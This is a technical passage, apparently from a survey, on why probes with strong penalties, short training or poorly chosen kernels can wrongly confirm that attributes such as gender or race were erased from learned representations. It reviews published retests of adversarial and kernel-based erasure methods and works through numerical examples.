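The evidence against the adversarial method is less clear. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce its published results, and they say they may have accidentally built a stronger adversary. They also found that the encoder and its adversary got stuck in poor solutions during training, so a better-trained encoder might leak less. Xie and colleagues name age as the attribute on Adult, but Moyer and colleagues name gender and argue that the shared data preparation specifies it. The guessing rate supports gender, since Sadeghi and colleagues report nearly the same rate (67.4%) for gender on Adult.

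Moyer and colleagues also explain in terms of information why an adversary gives false comfort. Write I(h; z) for the mutual information between the representation h and the attribute z, which is zero only if the two are independent. It satisfies

I(h; z) = H(z) − H(z | h),

where H(z) is the uncertainty about the attribute and H(z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who sees the representation. The second term equals the lowest log loss that any predictor can reach. A real adversary has a higher loss than that, so putting its loss into the formula makes the leak look smaller than it is.

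Their own method starts from a different identity. Because the encoder in their method sees only the input x, and not the attribute,

I(h; z) = I(h; x) − I(h; x | z).

The last term is the information that h adds about the input for someone who already knows the attribute. They estimate it with a decoder that rebuilds x from h and z. A poor decoder makes this term too small and the estimated leak too large, so this error would not hide a leak.

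A cautious estimate of the leak does not guarantee removal, because training balances reducing the leak against performance on the main task and may leave some of the leak in place. On Adult, the post-hoc probe still reached 77.6% accuracy on the paper's own representations. That was much lower than for the two earlier methods, but ten points above guessing.

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, tested adversarial training on seven datasets and the method of Moyer and colleagues on five of them. They gave their probe the same architecture as their training adversary, two layers with 256 and 128 units, and trained it on half as much data as they used for the encoder. After adversarial training, the probe's accuracy stayed well above chance on six of the seven datasets. On FaceScrub, a dataset of face photographs, the main task was to predict gender and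 the attribute to be removed was the person's identity. The probe's accuracy was 30.2% after adversarial training and 33.7% without it, compared with 1.4% for guessing.

One of the seven datasets, patient records with age as the attribute, also appears in the 2017 study, where logistic regression stayed near the majority rate. With adversarial training, Song and Shmatikov still predicted which of nine age ranges a patient belonged to with 32.0% accuracy, compared with 32.5% without it and 16.0% for guessing. They attribute their higher accuracies to the probe, since logistic regression is weaker than the network the encoder had trained against. However, the two studies also gave the encoder different main tasks.

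Even a new probe with the adversary's architecture can miss part of the signal. Song and Shmatikov showed this with a technique they call de-censoring:

1. Train a separate model to predict the attribute from the original inputs, and record the features it computes.
2. Train a small network to turn each censored vector into the features that the separate model computes for the same input.
3. Train the probe on the output of this small network.

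At test time, the small network receives only the censored vector, so it can make existing information about the person in a photograph easier to use but cannot add any. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs with race as the attribute, the network raised accuracy after adversarial training from 53.3% to 59.4%. Guessing scores 42.5%, and the ordinary probe reached 62.2% on uncensored vectors. Adversarial training therefore removed nearly half of the above-chance accuracy as measured by the ordinary probe, but only about a seventh as measured by the stronger one.

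On FaceScrub, de-censoring raised the accuracy to 40.4%, which is more than the ordinary probe had reached before any censoring. That probe was therefore underpowered from the start. (The paper lists the gain as 12.2 points, although its two accuracies differ by only 10.1.)

### The same classifier after rescaling

A probe can also fail even when it trains on frozen vectors and belongs to the right family. The papers behind two adversarial methods, Roy and Boddeti's entropy training and Jaiswal and colleagues' Adversarial Forgetting (2020), report near-perfect removal on Adult with almost no loss on the main task. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues rebuilt both methods in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) and found that classifiers using the supposedly clean representations still made very different decisions for the two groups, which should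 not happen if the attribute is gone.

To find the cause, they trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary, one hidden layer of 50 units, on the vectors with and without standard scaling, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The classifier could not predict the attribute at all from the unscaled vectors, but with scaling it did better than the majority rate of about 68%. They show the accuracies only as plots.

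Standard scaling cannot create information about individual people, because anyone can undo it with the same means and standard deviations, so the attribute must have been in the unscaled vectors too. Gupta and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may only hide the attribute from the adversary.

A likely explanation is that the encoder stored the attribute in very small numerical differences. A classifier needs large weights to use such differences, and training may stop before the weights have grown enough. In that case, the shortfall in accuracy is an optimisation error, and neither of the usual fixes for a weak probe (freezing the encoder or choosing a larger family of classifiers) would have helped.

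Gupta and colleagues also tried to fix the training adversary by adding batch normalisation, a layer that similarly rescales numbers inside the network. This made little difference, and they could still recover the attribute, perhaps because the encoder had learned another way to obscure it from the adversary.

Gupta and colleagues' result casts doubt on the chance-level accuracy that Roy and Boddeti reported for gender on Adult, even though Roy and Boddeti had trained a new adversary on frozen vectors. It does not refute that figure, because Gupta and colleagues trained their own encoders, with representations of only eight numbers. Their study also shares an author, Greg Ver Steeg, with the 2018 retest on Adult, so the two are not fully independent.

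### Tests that measured something else

The best-known claim of removing gender bias from word vectors was based on a projection rather than a probe. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined a word's gender bias as the projection of its vector on the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Their debiasing method sets the projection on a gender direction to zero for every word whose meaning is not gendered. Zhao and colleagues (2018) used a similar definition, but trained new vectors that concentrate gender in the last coordinate, which users can drop.

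By this definition, the first method removes the bias completely. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether a classifier could still recover it. They took the 2,500 most male-biased and the 2,500 most female-biased words according to the original vectors, leaving out words such as "mother" and "king". They trained a support vector machine with a radial-basis kernel on 1,000 of these words and tested it on the other 4,000, where guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored 88.9% on the vectors from the first method, compared with 98.3% before debiasing, and 96.5% on the vectors from the second method, compared with 98.7% for ordinary vectors trained on the same text.

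They also sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without giving the algorithm any gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias of 92.5% of the words for the first method and 85.6% for the second. The algorithm could not have memorized labels it never saw, so this is good evidence that the remaining structure is real.

This is because debiasing moves words relative to "he" and "she" but hardly changes their positions relative to each other. For example, the vector for "nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg chose the most biased words, so their accuracies probably overstate how well a classifier would do on an average word. The accuracies still show that information can remain when the projection is zero.

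The speech study is harder to classify. In *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019) considered a voice assistant whose encoder runs on the user's device and sends only the representation to a server, which turns it into text. They used adversarial training to hide the speaker's identity and measured the result in two ways.

The first test was to identify which of 251 known speakers had produced a recording. Accuracy was 46.3% for an encoder trained only to recognise speech, and 2.5% after the strongest adversarial training. The classifier was the training adversary, which the researchers had trained for five more epochs on the frozen encoder. Even 2.5% is above chance, since it means about 13 correct answers on 502 test recordings, compared with two expected from guessing.

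The second test was verification, in which a system decides whether two samples come from the same person. It used 29 speakers who were not in the training data. The measure was the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system accepts impostors and rejects genuine speakers at the same rate. Guessing gives 50%, and a higher rate means better privacy. With adversarial training, the rate fell from 23.1% to 19.6%, and it fell for both men and women. It should have risen if the training had hidden the speakers' identities.

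With only 29 speakers, the fall may be partly due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that adversarial training did not make verification harder. The training also raised the speech recogniser's word error rate slightly, from 10.9% to 12.5%.

The two tests differ in almost every respect, so this contrast alone does not show that the first classifier was weak. The verification system had a different architecture and performed a different task. It also trained on about 1,400 hours of speech, much of it copies with added noise, while the adversary trained on 97 hours. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have had too little capacity or seen too few speakers, but did not test either explanation. The first test measured how well one classifier could identify 251 familiar voices, which is weak evidence about the privacy of a new user.

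### Stronger probes that found little

The clearest success in these studies was the method of Moyer and colleagues, which Song and Shmatikov tested on Places365, a set of photographs. The main task was to tell indoor from outdoor scenes, and the attribute to be removed was the exact type of scene. Censoring the vectors cut the probe's accuracy from 31.0% to 2.3%, where guessing scored 1.4%, but cut accuracy on the main task only from 91.4% to 89.8%. De-censoring raised the probe's accuracy to just 3.1%, so even the stronger probe recovered only about 6% of the original above-chance accuracy.

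In these figures, an answer may count as correct if the right scene is among the probe's five best guesses. The dataset has 365 equally common scene types, so a single random guess would be right 0.27% of the time, and 1.4% is about five times that. This would not change the comparison, because the same rule would apply to all the accuracies.

The same method did worse on other datasets. On FaceScrub, the probe still identified people with 10.6% accuracy, and de-censoring raised this to 16.4%. Song and Shmatikov gave the leakage term a weight of only 0.0001, which may be part of the reason. But on FaceScrub and two other datasets, raising that weight stopped the network from learning its main task and did not reduce the leak.

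Ordinary adversarial training also brought the probe close to chance on one dataset, a collection of photo albums called PIPA. The main task was to identify a person, and the attribute was whether two faces came from the same photograph. The probe scored 70.0% after censoring, compared with 88.0% before and 68.5% for guessing. Censoring also reduced accuracy on the main task from 77.3% to 52.0%. The researchers do not report de-censoring for this dataset, so the result depends only on the ordinary probe.

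On German, the dataset of 1,000 bank customers, Moyer and colleagues give a guessing rate of 72.5% for age. Their post-hoc probe scored 71.7% on the VFAE's representations and 69.8% on their own, so by this test age had been removed from both. It scored 81.1% on the adversarial method's representations. If the guessing rate is right, that score is a good positive control, because it shows that the probe could find age with so little data. But Sadeghi and colleagues put the guessing rate at about 81%, and if they are right, the probe found nothing there either. The two papers may have used different splits or age groups. Moyer and colleagues say that the small dataset does not separate the methods.

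Gupta and colleagues offer a different kind of support for their method, which also minimises an upper limit on the mutual information. They trained five types of classifier on each method's representations to predict the main label. They scored each method by how much accuracy it allowed at different limits on the gap between the two groups' rates of positive decisions. On Adult, their method scored between 0.25 and 0.33 with every type of classifier. An adversarial method called LAFTR scored 0.26 with a support vector machine but only 0.09 with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Their method thus held up with stronger classifiers, but none of these classifiers tried to recover the attribute.

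### The cases side by side

In the first seven rows, a later test found the attribute, and in the last four it found little or nothing. Xie and colleagues show their accuracies for the attribute on Adult and the patient records only in a plot, so those entries have no exact number.

| Retest | Attribute and data | First measurement | Later measurement | Guessing | Why the results differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
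| Subramanian and colleagues | Sentiment, reviews | 51.9% | 85.2% | 50% if balanced | Weak probe: still training against the encoder |
| Moyer and colleagues | Gender, Adult (adversarial method and VFAE) | Near the majority rate | 88.8% and 88.2% | 67.5% | Weak probe: family too narrow |
| Song and Shmatikov | Age range, patient records | Near the majority rate | 32.0% | 16.0% | Weak probe: family too narrow, though the main task also differed |
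| Gupta and colleagues | Gender, Adult (two adversarial methods) | No better than guessing | Above guessing (plotted) | About 68% | Weak probe: right family, but vectors not rescaled |
| Gonen and Goldberg | Gender bias, word vectors of Bolukbasi and colleagues | Projection of zero | 88.9% | 50% | No probe: measured one direction |
| Gonen and Goldberg | Gender bias, word vectors of Zhao and colleagues | Reduced projection | 96.5% | 50% | No probe: measured one direction |
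| Srivastava and colleagues | Speaker identity, speech | 2.5% accuracy | 19.6% equal error rate | 0.4% accuracy, 50% error rate | Different task; the classifier may also have been weak |
| Song and Shmatikov | Scene type, Places365 (information-based method) | 2.3% | 3.1% after de-censoring | 1.4% | Removal nearly confirmed |
| Song and Shmatikov | Same photograph, PIPA (adversarial method) | None reported | 70.0% | 68.5% | Near chance, with a large loss on the main task |
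| Moyer and colleagues | Age, German (VFAE) | Near the majority rate | 71.7% | 72.5% | Removal confirmed, but on little data and with a disputed guessing rate |
| Moyer and colleagues | Age, German (their own method) | None reported | 69.8% | 72.5% | At chance, with the same reservations |

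## How do regularisation, short training and early stopping hide a signal?

Gupta and colleagues' classifier could not detect the attribute until they rescaled the vectors, probably because the encoder had stored it in very small numerical differences. Erasure often leaves such differences behind, and a probe can miss them because its training penalises large weights, is too short, or stops when progress seems to have stalled.

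### Why erasure leaves small signals

Most erasure methods remove whatever a classifier or statistical measure can detect, and detection usually depends on how much the vectors vary in a given direction. Iterative nullspace projection, for example, stops once a new classifier does no better than chance. If that classifier's training penalises large weights, the method can stop while a low-variance but perfectly informative direction remains. An evaluator who uses a probe with the same penalty will miss the same direction and wrongly confirm that the concept was erased.

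Measures of dependence have a similar weakness. Obliviator and the method of Simai and colleagues both train an encoder to reduce HSIC, the kernel-based measure of dependence between vector and attribute. In an appendix, Simai and colleagues prove that HSIC can shrink without any loss of information. They multiply a representation by a positive number *a*, which, like standard scaling, leaves its information unchanged. A Gaussian kernel compares two vectors by their distance, so as *a* approaches zero, the kernel's value becomes nearly the same for every pair and HSIC approaches zero.

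They use this proof to criticise HSIC as a measure of what a method has preserved, but the same arithmetic applies when HSIC is used to measure how much of the attribute remains. Suppose the representation is a single number, +1 for women and −1 for men, and the kernel is exp(−(z − z′)²). Shrinking the numbers to ±0.001 divides HSIC by about 245,000, although the sign still gives each person's gender.

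To stop the encoder from exploiting this, Simai and colleagues rescale each vector to length one before they compute HSIC. Akbari and colleagues also normalise each vector, which worked better in their experiments than giving every feature the same variance. Normalising the length prevents the encoder from shrinking the whole vector, but the encoder could still shrink one coordinate relative to the others. Neither paper shows that this happened.

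Erasure methods that learn from a classifier or a scale-dependent measure tend to leave small signals behind. LEACE avoids this by making the class averages equal in every direction, however small the original difference, at least on the data used to fit it.

### A penalty can hide a perfect signal

Logistic regression with an L2 penalty chooses the weight w and an intercept b to minimise

½w² + C · (sum of the log losses).

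A smaller C means a stronger penalty. The intercept, which sets the prediction when the feature is zero, carries no penalty.

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 examples, 63.1% of them in the larger class. This is roughly the balance of race labels in DIAL-SENTIMENT, a collection of tweets that Akbari and colleagues use. The representation has one feature, which is +0.001 for the larger class and −0.001 for the smaller one, so the feature's sign identifies the attribute perfectly.

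With w = 0, the best intercept is log(0.631/0.369) = 0.54, which gives every example a 63.1% probability of belonging to the larger class. Raising w improves all the predictions a little. At C = 1, the losses pull w upwards with a force of

0.001 × (6,310 × 0.369 + 3,690 × 0.631) = 4.66,

while the penalty pulls it back with a force of w. The two balance near w = 4.65, just below 4.66 because the pull weakens slightly as the predictions improve. A weight of 4.65 on a feature of 0.001 moves the log-odds by only 0.005. That can't overcome an intercept of 0.54, so the probe always guesses the larger class and scores 63.1%, exactly chance level.

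| C | Weight | Log-odds for the larger class | Log-odds for the smaller class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.65 | 0.540 | 0.531 | 63.1% |
| 10 | 45.6 | 0.570 | 0.479 | 63.1% |
| 100 | 382 | 0.834 | 0.071 | 63.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,600 | 1.93 | −1.28 | 100% |

Accuracy stays at chance level until C reaches about 120, then jumps to 100%. An evaluator who tried every power of ten from 0.001 to 100 would find no leakage at any setting and might be reassured that the results agree.

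Rescaling the feature solves the problem without changing C. If the feature is ±1, the weight at C = 1 is about 7.2 and the probe classifies every example correctly. The result depends on the product of C, the number of examples and the squared size of the feature, which has to exceed about 1.2 in this example. Making the feature ten times larger therefore helps as much as raising C a hundredfold.

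The probe in the first row has learned to tell the classes apart. It gives everyone in the larger class log-odds of 0.540 and everyone in the smaller class 0.531, so a cutoff between those values would separate the classes perfectly. Accuracy doesn't show this because it is calculated with a cutoff of zero, and both values are above it. The average log loss falls by only about 0.002, from 0.658.

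If the classes were the same size, the intercept would be zero, and any positive weight, however small, would classify every example correctly. But the probe can still miss the signal when the classes are balanced, because real vectors have other coordinates. If the vectors also have 100 coordinates of pure noise, each with a variance of 1, then in a sample of 10,000 each noise coordinate correlates slightly with the attribute by chance, and the probe gives it a weight of around 0.02. Together, these weights change a new example's log-odds by about 0.2 in a random direction. The real signal changes the log-odds by only 0.005, so accuracy is about 51%.

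The penalty causes this result. It hardly affects the noise weights, which are already small, but it holds the useful weight at about 5 when it would need to be in the hundreds. At C = 100, the accuracy would be about 99%.

### Too little regularisation also hides signals

Always turning the penalty off can also hide a signal. Suppose the data are normally distributed with two equal classes, and there are only 300 training vectors. Each vector has 270 coordinates of variance 1, and the attribute shifts one coordinate up or down by one standard deviation. The best linear probe would be right 84% of the time. By standard approximations, a least-squares probe would be right about 59% of the time on new examples without a penalty, and about 77% with a very heavy one.

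The unpenalised probe corrects for correlations among 270 coordinates, but 300 examples are too few to estimate them. Under a heavy penalty, the probe only compares the average vectors of the two classes, which are much easier to estimate. The probe therefore needs a strong penalty to detect a large signal among many noisy coordinates, but a weak one to detect the feature of ±0.001. The evaluator doesn't know beforehand which kind of signal remains after erasure.

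Accuracy on the training data helps distinguish the two errors. A probe that overfits does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, but the penalised probe above scores 63.1% on both.

### How training length hides a signal

Even without a penalty, training takes longer to find a signal in a direction where the vectors vary little. Consider a linear probe trained by gradient descent on squared error, and a direction that is uncorrelated with the others. Write λ for the variance of the vectors in this direction (not the adversary's weight, as before), w* for the best weight and η for the learning rate. The slope of the loss is λ(w − w*), so each step changes the weight from w to

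w − ηλ(w − w*).

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the best weight by 1 − ηλ. Starting from zero, the share of the best weight that the probe has learned after t steps is

1 − (1 − ηλ)^t.

The table applies this formula with η = 0.1.

| Variance of the direction | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
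| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

After 1,000 training steps, a probe has therefore fully learned a signal in the direction with a variance of 1, but only a hundredth of a signal in the direction with a variance of 0.0001. Its training loss may look almost flat by then, because it is falling so slowly.

A higher learning rate η helps only up to a point. If η exceeds 2 divided by the largest variance, the steps along the direction with that variance overshoot by more each time and training diverges. When the largest variance is 1, η has to stay below 2, and even at 1.9, learning 63% of the faintest signal takes about 5,300 steps. Rescaling the coordinates to equal variance removes this limit if they are uncorrelated.

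Logistic regression behaves in much the same way. If the classes are unbalanced as before but the feature is ±0.01 (a variance of about 0.0001), 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 move the log-odds by 0.005, as happened with the smaller feature and a penalty of C = 1. The probe again always predicts the larger class. It needs about 106,000 steps to classify the smaller class correctly.

Many researchers train probes with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradient. This removes much of the disadvantage of a small gradient, but one step still rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate. For the feature of ±0.001, a linear probe needs a weight of about 440, which would take about 440,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. A network needs fewer steps because it adds up many hidden units, each of which contributes a product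 of weights from two layers.

### Early stopping acts like a penalty

Early stopping and an L2 penalty both hold back directions with little variance. If a probe minimises half the average squared error plus ½αw², and trains to the end, its share of the best weight is

λ/(λ + α).

When the variance λ is small, the penalised probe learns a share of the signal of roughly λ/α. Without a penalty, the share after t steps at learning rate η is roughly ηtλ. These shares are equal if α = 1/(ηt), so stopping after 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 acts much like a penalty with α = 0.01. For variances of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, the penalised probe learns 99%, 50% and 1% of the signal, while the probe that stops early learns 100%, 63% and 1%. With small steps, the two shares never differ by more than about 20 percentage points.

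The match is not exact for other losses or optimisers, but it explains why removing the penalty may change nothing, since an unpenalised probe can still behave like a heavily penalised one if it trains only briefly. It also explains why people stop early. The probe learns noise in low-variance directions late as well, so stopping early keeps it from learning both that noise and any signal of the same scale.

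A common version of early stopping sets some examples aside, measures accuracy on them after each pass through the training data, and stops when accuracy hasn't improved for a set number of passes, called the patience. In the logistic example with a feature of ±0.01, accuracy stays at 63.1% for about 106,000 steps and then rises to 100%. A rule based on accuracy would almost certainly stop training long before that rise. The log loss falls throughout, but a rule based on log loss could also stop too early if it requires a minimum improvement.

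### What scikit-learn does by default

*LogisticRegression* in scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, applies both a penalty and a stopping rule by default. According to its documentation, the default is an L2 penalty with C = 1, the setting that hid the perfect signal above. Users can turn the penalty off by setting C to infinity. The older version 0.22 had the same default penalty, value of C, solver, tolerance and iteration limit.

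The default solver, lbfgs, runs for at most 100 iterations. It adapts its steps to its estimate of the loss's curvature, so the formula for gradient descent does not apply and 100 iterations may be enough. The limit can still matter when the coordinates have very different scales. Scikit-learn records the number of iterations, so users can check whether the solver reached the limit.

The solver may also stop sooner because it has met its convergence tolerance, which is 0.0001 by default. If the tolerance applies to the slope of the average loss, a feature of ±0.0002 in the unbalanced example would produce a slope of only 0.00009. The solver would then leave the feature unused even with the penalty turned off.

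Neural network probes have different defaults. In scikit-learn's *MLPClassifier*, the penalty strength, alpha, is 0.0001 by default, and the software divides the penalty term by the number of examples. For a probe without hidden layers, this would correspond to C = 10,000, a much weaker penalty than the default for logistic regression. It would not hide the feature of ±0.001.

The training length might hide a signal. By default, the network trains with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, on batches of 200 examples or on all of them at once if there are fewer. It makes at most 200 passes through the data, and stops earlier if the training loss fails to improve by more than 0.0001 for ten passes in a row. The first pass sets the initial loss for comparison, so training can end after about 11 passes.

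| Training examples | Steps per pass | Steps in 11 passes | Steps in 200 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 11 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 55 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 550 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 5,500 | 100,000 |

With 1,000 examples, the network takes at most 1,000 steps of about 0.001, so a weight can move by roughly 1 at most. Even if the weights of all 100 hidden units in the default network moved as far as possible in the most useful direction, the feature of ±0.001 would change the log-odds by less than 0.2. With 63.1% of the examples in the larger class, that is too little to change any prediction. So on this small dataset, default logistic regression misses the signal because of its penalty, and the default network misses it because training is too short. More data would help the network partly because the same 200 passes would contain more steps.

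The documentation recommends the lbfgs solver for small datasets, where it can train the network faster and more accurately than Adam. In scikit-learn 0.20, *sklearn.neural_network.MLPClassifier* already had the same penalty, limit on passes and patience.

Stopping based on held-out accuracy is off by default. Turning it on holds out a tenth of the training data for the accuracy check. With 1,000 examples, accuracy is measured on only 100, so the smallest possible improvement is one percentage point.

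### Stopping before learning begins

On some signals, a probe makes almost no progress at first, even when the features are large. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the attribute is their product. This is the parity of the two features, the four-quadrant pattern described earlier, which logistic regression could not learn.

A hidden unit that squares its input can learn parity, because a(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)²/2 contains the term a·u₁·u₂·x₁x₂. The rest is a constant, which an intercept can cancel. Suppose the probe's output is

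c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + a·u₁·u₂·x₁x₂,

where a, u₁ and u₂ start at 0.1, c₁ at 0.1 and c₂ at 0.05. At the start, the useful term is only ±0.001 and the linear part decides every prediction, so accuracy is 50%.

The log loss pushes each of the weights a, u₁ and u₂ upwards in proportion to the product of the other two, so they hardly move while all three are small. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step of ordinary gradient descent raises each from 0.1 to 0.10005. Each weight grows faster as the others get larger. With 1,000 examples and five steps per pass, training goes as follows.

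| Passes | Each of a, u₁ and u₂ | Training loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.694 | 50% |
| 11 | 0.103 | 0.694 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.133 | 0.692 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.200 | 0.689 | 75% |
| 300 | 0.39 | 0.663 | 100% |
| 400 | 1.31 | 0.10 | 100% |

Under scikit-learn's patience rule, this probe would stop after 11 passes because the loss falls by only about 0.00004 per pass. Its accuracy would be 50%, and the flat loss curve would make it look as if training had converged. Longer patience alone would not be enough, because the loss does not fall by more than 0.0001 per pass until about pass 224, past the default limit of 200.

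A real network would usually learn this example faster, because it has many hidden units, some of which start out close to useful, and because Adam enlarges the steps when gradients are small. But training time grows quickly as signals get harder. Starting from the same weights of 0.1, the unit takes about 2,000 steps to learn the parity of two features, while a similar unit that cubes its input would take about 10,000 to learn the parity of three. The two-feature case would also take about 100 times as long if x₁ and x₂ were ±0.1 instead of ±1.

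### Evidence from trained encoders

The rescaling test by Gupta and colleagues fits this account, but they did not vary the penalty or the length of training, so it is unclear which of the two stopped the classifier from using the unscaled vectors.

Akbari and colleagues report a similar failure in an appendix. They trained an encoder with four hidden layers to remove an attribute in a single round, instead of using Obliviator's usual repeated refinement. Their neural probes, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, scored at chance. A support vector machine with a radial-basis kernel scored about 80% on the same representations.

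They then applied one of Obliviator's refinement steps, which turns the vectors into a smaller set of features, and trained the neural probes again. This time the probes did about as well as the support vector machine. Like rescaling, this step cannot add information about a person. Akbari and colleagues attribute the earlier result to "training difficulty", and the probes' later success supports that explanation.

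However, the refinement changes the arrangement of the data as well as its scale and number of coordinates, so the experiment doesn't show whether longer training or a different penalty would have been enough.

The same appendix treats low training accuracy as evidence of erasure. As Obliviator proceeds, a network with five hidden layers predicts the attribute less and less accurately on its own training data, until it is close to chance. Akbari and colleagues argue that a flexible classifier's failure to overfit suggests that the groups overlap. The low training accuracy does rule out the possibility that the probe merely memorised its training data. But an over-penalised or barely trained probe also fails on its training data, so the result is convincing only if the same network can learn a comparably small signal.

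Simai and colleagues use a probe with five hidden layers. It trains for up to 200 passes, the same limit as scikit-learn's default network, but in batches of 4,096 examples instead of 200. If they trained it on all 295,079 biographies outside the test split of *Null It Out*, 200 passes would take about 14,600 steps, compared with about 295,000 in batches of 200. Their learning rate is three times scikit-learn's, which makes up for only part of the difference.

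Their penalty is also on a different scale. They use NAdamW, a relative of Adam, with a weight decay of 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.003. NAdamW usually shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the product of these two numbers, which is 0.015%. A step adds at most about 0.003 to a weight, so growth and shrinkage balance at a weight of roughly 20. In a linear probe, that limit would hide the feature of ±0.001 in the unbalanced example, because the feature could move the log-odds by only 0.02. A network with five hidden layers multiplies several weights together and could produce a much larger effect, so the limit need not hide the feature from their probe.

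## How much does the choice and tuning of the probe change the result?

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, a probe with the same polynomial kernel as the erasure method predicted gender with 59% accuracy, while a probe with a polynomial kernel but different settings reached 98%. Most readers would call these the same type of probe, so an evaluator who reports only that "a kernel classifier" failed omits the kernel settings, which can change the result this much.

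### Erasing under one kernel

A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two vectors, and it corresponds to a list of features calculated from each vector. For vectors with two numbers, the kernel (γx·y + α)² corresponds to six features: a constant, the two numbers, their squares and their product. γ and α set the weight of each feature, and a higher power adds products with more factors.

The erasure method has three steps:

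1. Calculate the kernel features of every vector. The full calculation is too slow for large datasets, so the researchers use an approximation with fewer features.
2. Play the R-LACE game on these features, deleting a single direction.
3. Train a small network to turn each original vector into a new one whose kernel features match the erased ones.

The last step returns ordinary vectors, which an evaluator can probe with any other kernel. But the network's training compares only the chosen kernel's features, so it does not penalize gender information left in features that another kernel would use.

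A one-number representation shows how this can happen. Suppose two thirds of the women are at −1 and one third at 2, while two thirds of the men are at 1 and one third at −2. Both groups have an average of 0 and an average square of 2. With equal numbers of men and women, logistic regression on x and x² learns weights of zero and does no better than chance. Raising the power of the kernel from two to three adds x³ as a feature, and the rule "woman if x³ − 2.5x is positive" then classifies everyone correctly.

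The paper also reports that a kernel probe identified gender with over 99% accuracy after linear erasure. The kernel method therefore gave hardly more protection than a linear one against a polynomial kernel with the wrong settings. Ravfogel and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their results and say that completely erasing a nonlinearly encoded concept is an open problem.

### Ten probes instead of one

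Many earlier studies of erasure used scikit-learn's default network as their nonlinear probe, with the stopping rule that can end training too soon. Akbari and colleagues replaced it with ten probes and reported the highest accuracy among them. Three were their network with two hidden layers, trained from different random seeds. The other seven were support vector machines with a radial-basis kernel, each with a different pair of values for the kernel setting γ (from 0.5 to 10) and the penalty setting C (from 1 to 10).

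They applied these probes to five earlier methods as well as their own. The table shows how far above chance the probes still scored after the best earlier method was applied.

| Dataset and attribute | Chance level | Fine-tuned BERT | Frozen BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-MENTION, race | 50% | 12 points | 12 points |
| DIAL-SENTIMENT, race | 63.1% | 13 points | 9 points |
| Bias in Bios, gender | 53.7% | 14 points | 8 points |

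"Fine-tuned" means the researchers had first trained BERT further on the main task. The erasure methods could also use the main-task labels in the fine-tuned setting but not in the frozen one, so the larger gaps in the fine-tuned column may have more than one cause.

These gaps show that the earlier methods left the attribute recoverable. Akbari and colleagues do not report the default network's accuracy on the same vectors, so it is unclear how much of the attribute that network would have missed.

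Obliviator's own scores are harder to interpret. Akbari and colleagues kept running the method until the probes were close to chance, so those probes' failure can't serve as an independent test. Probes that weren't used to decide when to stop provide better evidence. A network with five hidden layers and random forests of 100 trees found no more gender information in the biographies than the original ten probes did. Simai and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, also ran Obliviator on frozen BERT vectors. The gender accuracy of their own five-layer probe fell to about 56%, roughly two points above chance, but profession accuracy was then only 56% to 61%.

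A weak probe would also have made Obliviator look much faster. On fine-tuned BERT vectors, with profession labels available, Obliviator took about 5,900 seconds to reduce gender accuracy from 99.4% to chance. It spent 5,596 of those seconds reducing it from 63% to chance. Someone whose probe had already dropped to chance when accuracy reached 63% would have stopped after about five minutes instead of more than an hour and a half.

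### When a kernel machine beats a network

The probes in the Obliviator paper disagreed most on the output of a one-round encoder, where, as described earlier, the neural networks scored at chance and a support vector machine scored about 80%. The paper uses this kind of encoder in an appendix to argue that erasure has to be gradual, because the one-round version stopped improving before all the gender information was gone. With neural probes alone, its erasure would apparently have looked complete, and the argument for the gradual method would have lost much of its support.

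Akbari and colleagues suggest how an encoder can keep a network from predicting an attribute without removing the attribute. Because an encoder is a fixed function, it can mix the two groups together in a way that is reversible in principle. The attribute is removed only when the groups' distributions match.

Suppose an encoder places everyone on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 100 equal stripes that alternate between women and men. With 2,000 training examples, a probe that copies the label of the nearest training example is right about 97.5% of the time and makes mistakes only near the edges of the stripes. The output of a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units is a graph of straight segments with at most one bend per unit, so the network needs at least 98 units to cross zero at all 99 boundaries. Scikit-learn's default network has 100, so training would have to put nearly every bend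 in the right place.

A support vector machine does well on the stripes only if its kernel has a suitable width. The radial-basis kernel gives two points at distance d a similarity of exp(−γd²). With γ = 10, points ten stripes apart still have a similarity of 0.90, so the machine would almost certainly fail to separate the stripes. If the evaluator multiplies all the input values by 100, points in neighbouring stripes are typically one unit apart and have a similarity of 0.00005, and the same machine can then separate the stripes.

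This is why γ = 10 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the vectors. Akbari and colleagues say their machine with γ = 10 and C = 10 has a coarse boundary, but by their own definition of γ later in the appendix, a large value makes the kernel narrow and allows a very detailed boundary. That detail is probably why the machine detected a signal that the networks had missed. Their seven settings cover only a twentyfold range of γ and a tenfold range of C, so they could also have missed a signal that is detectable only with a much narrower kernel.

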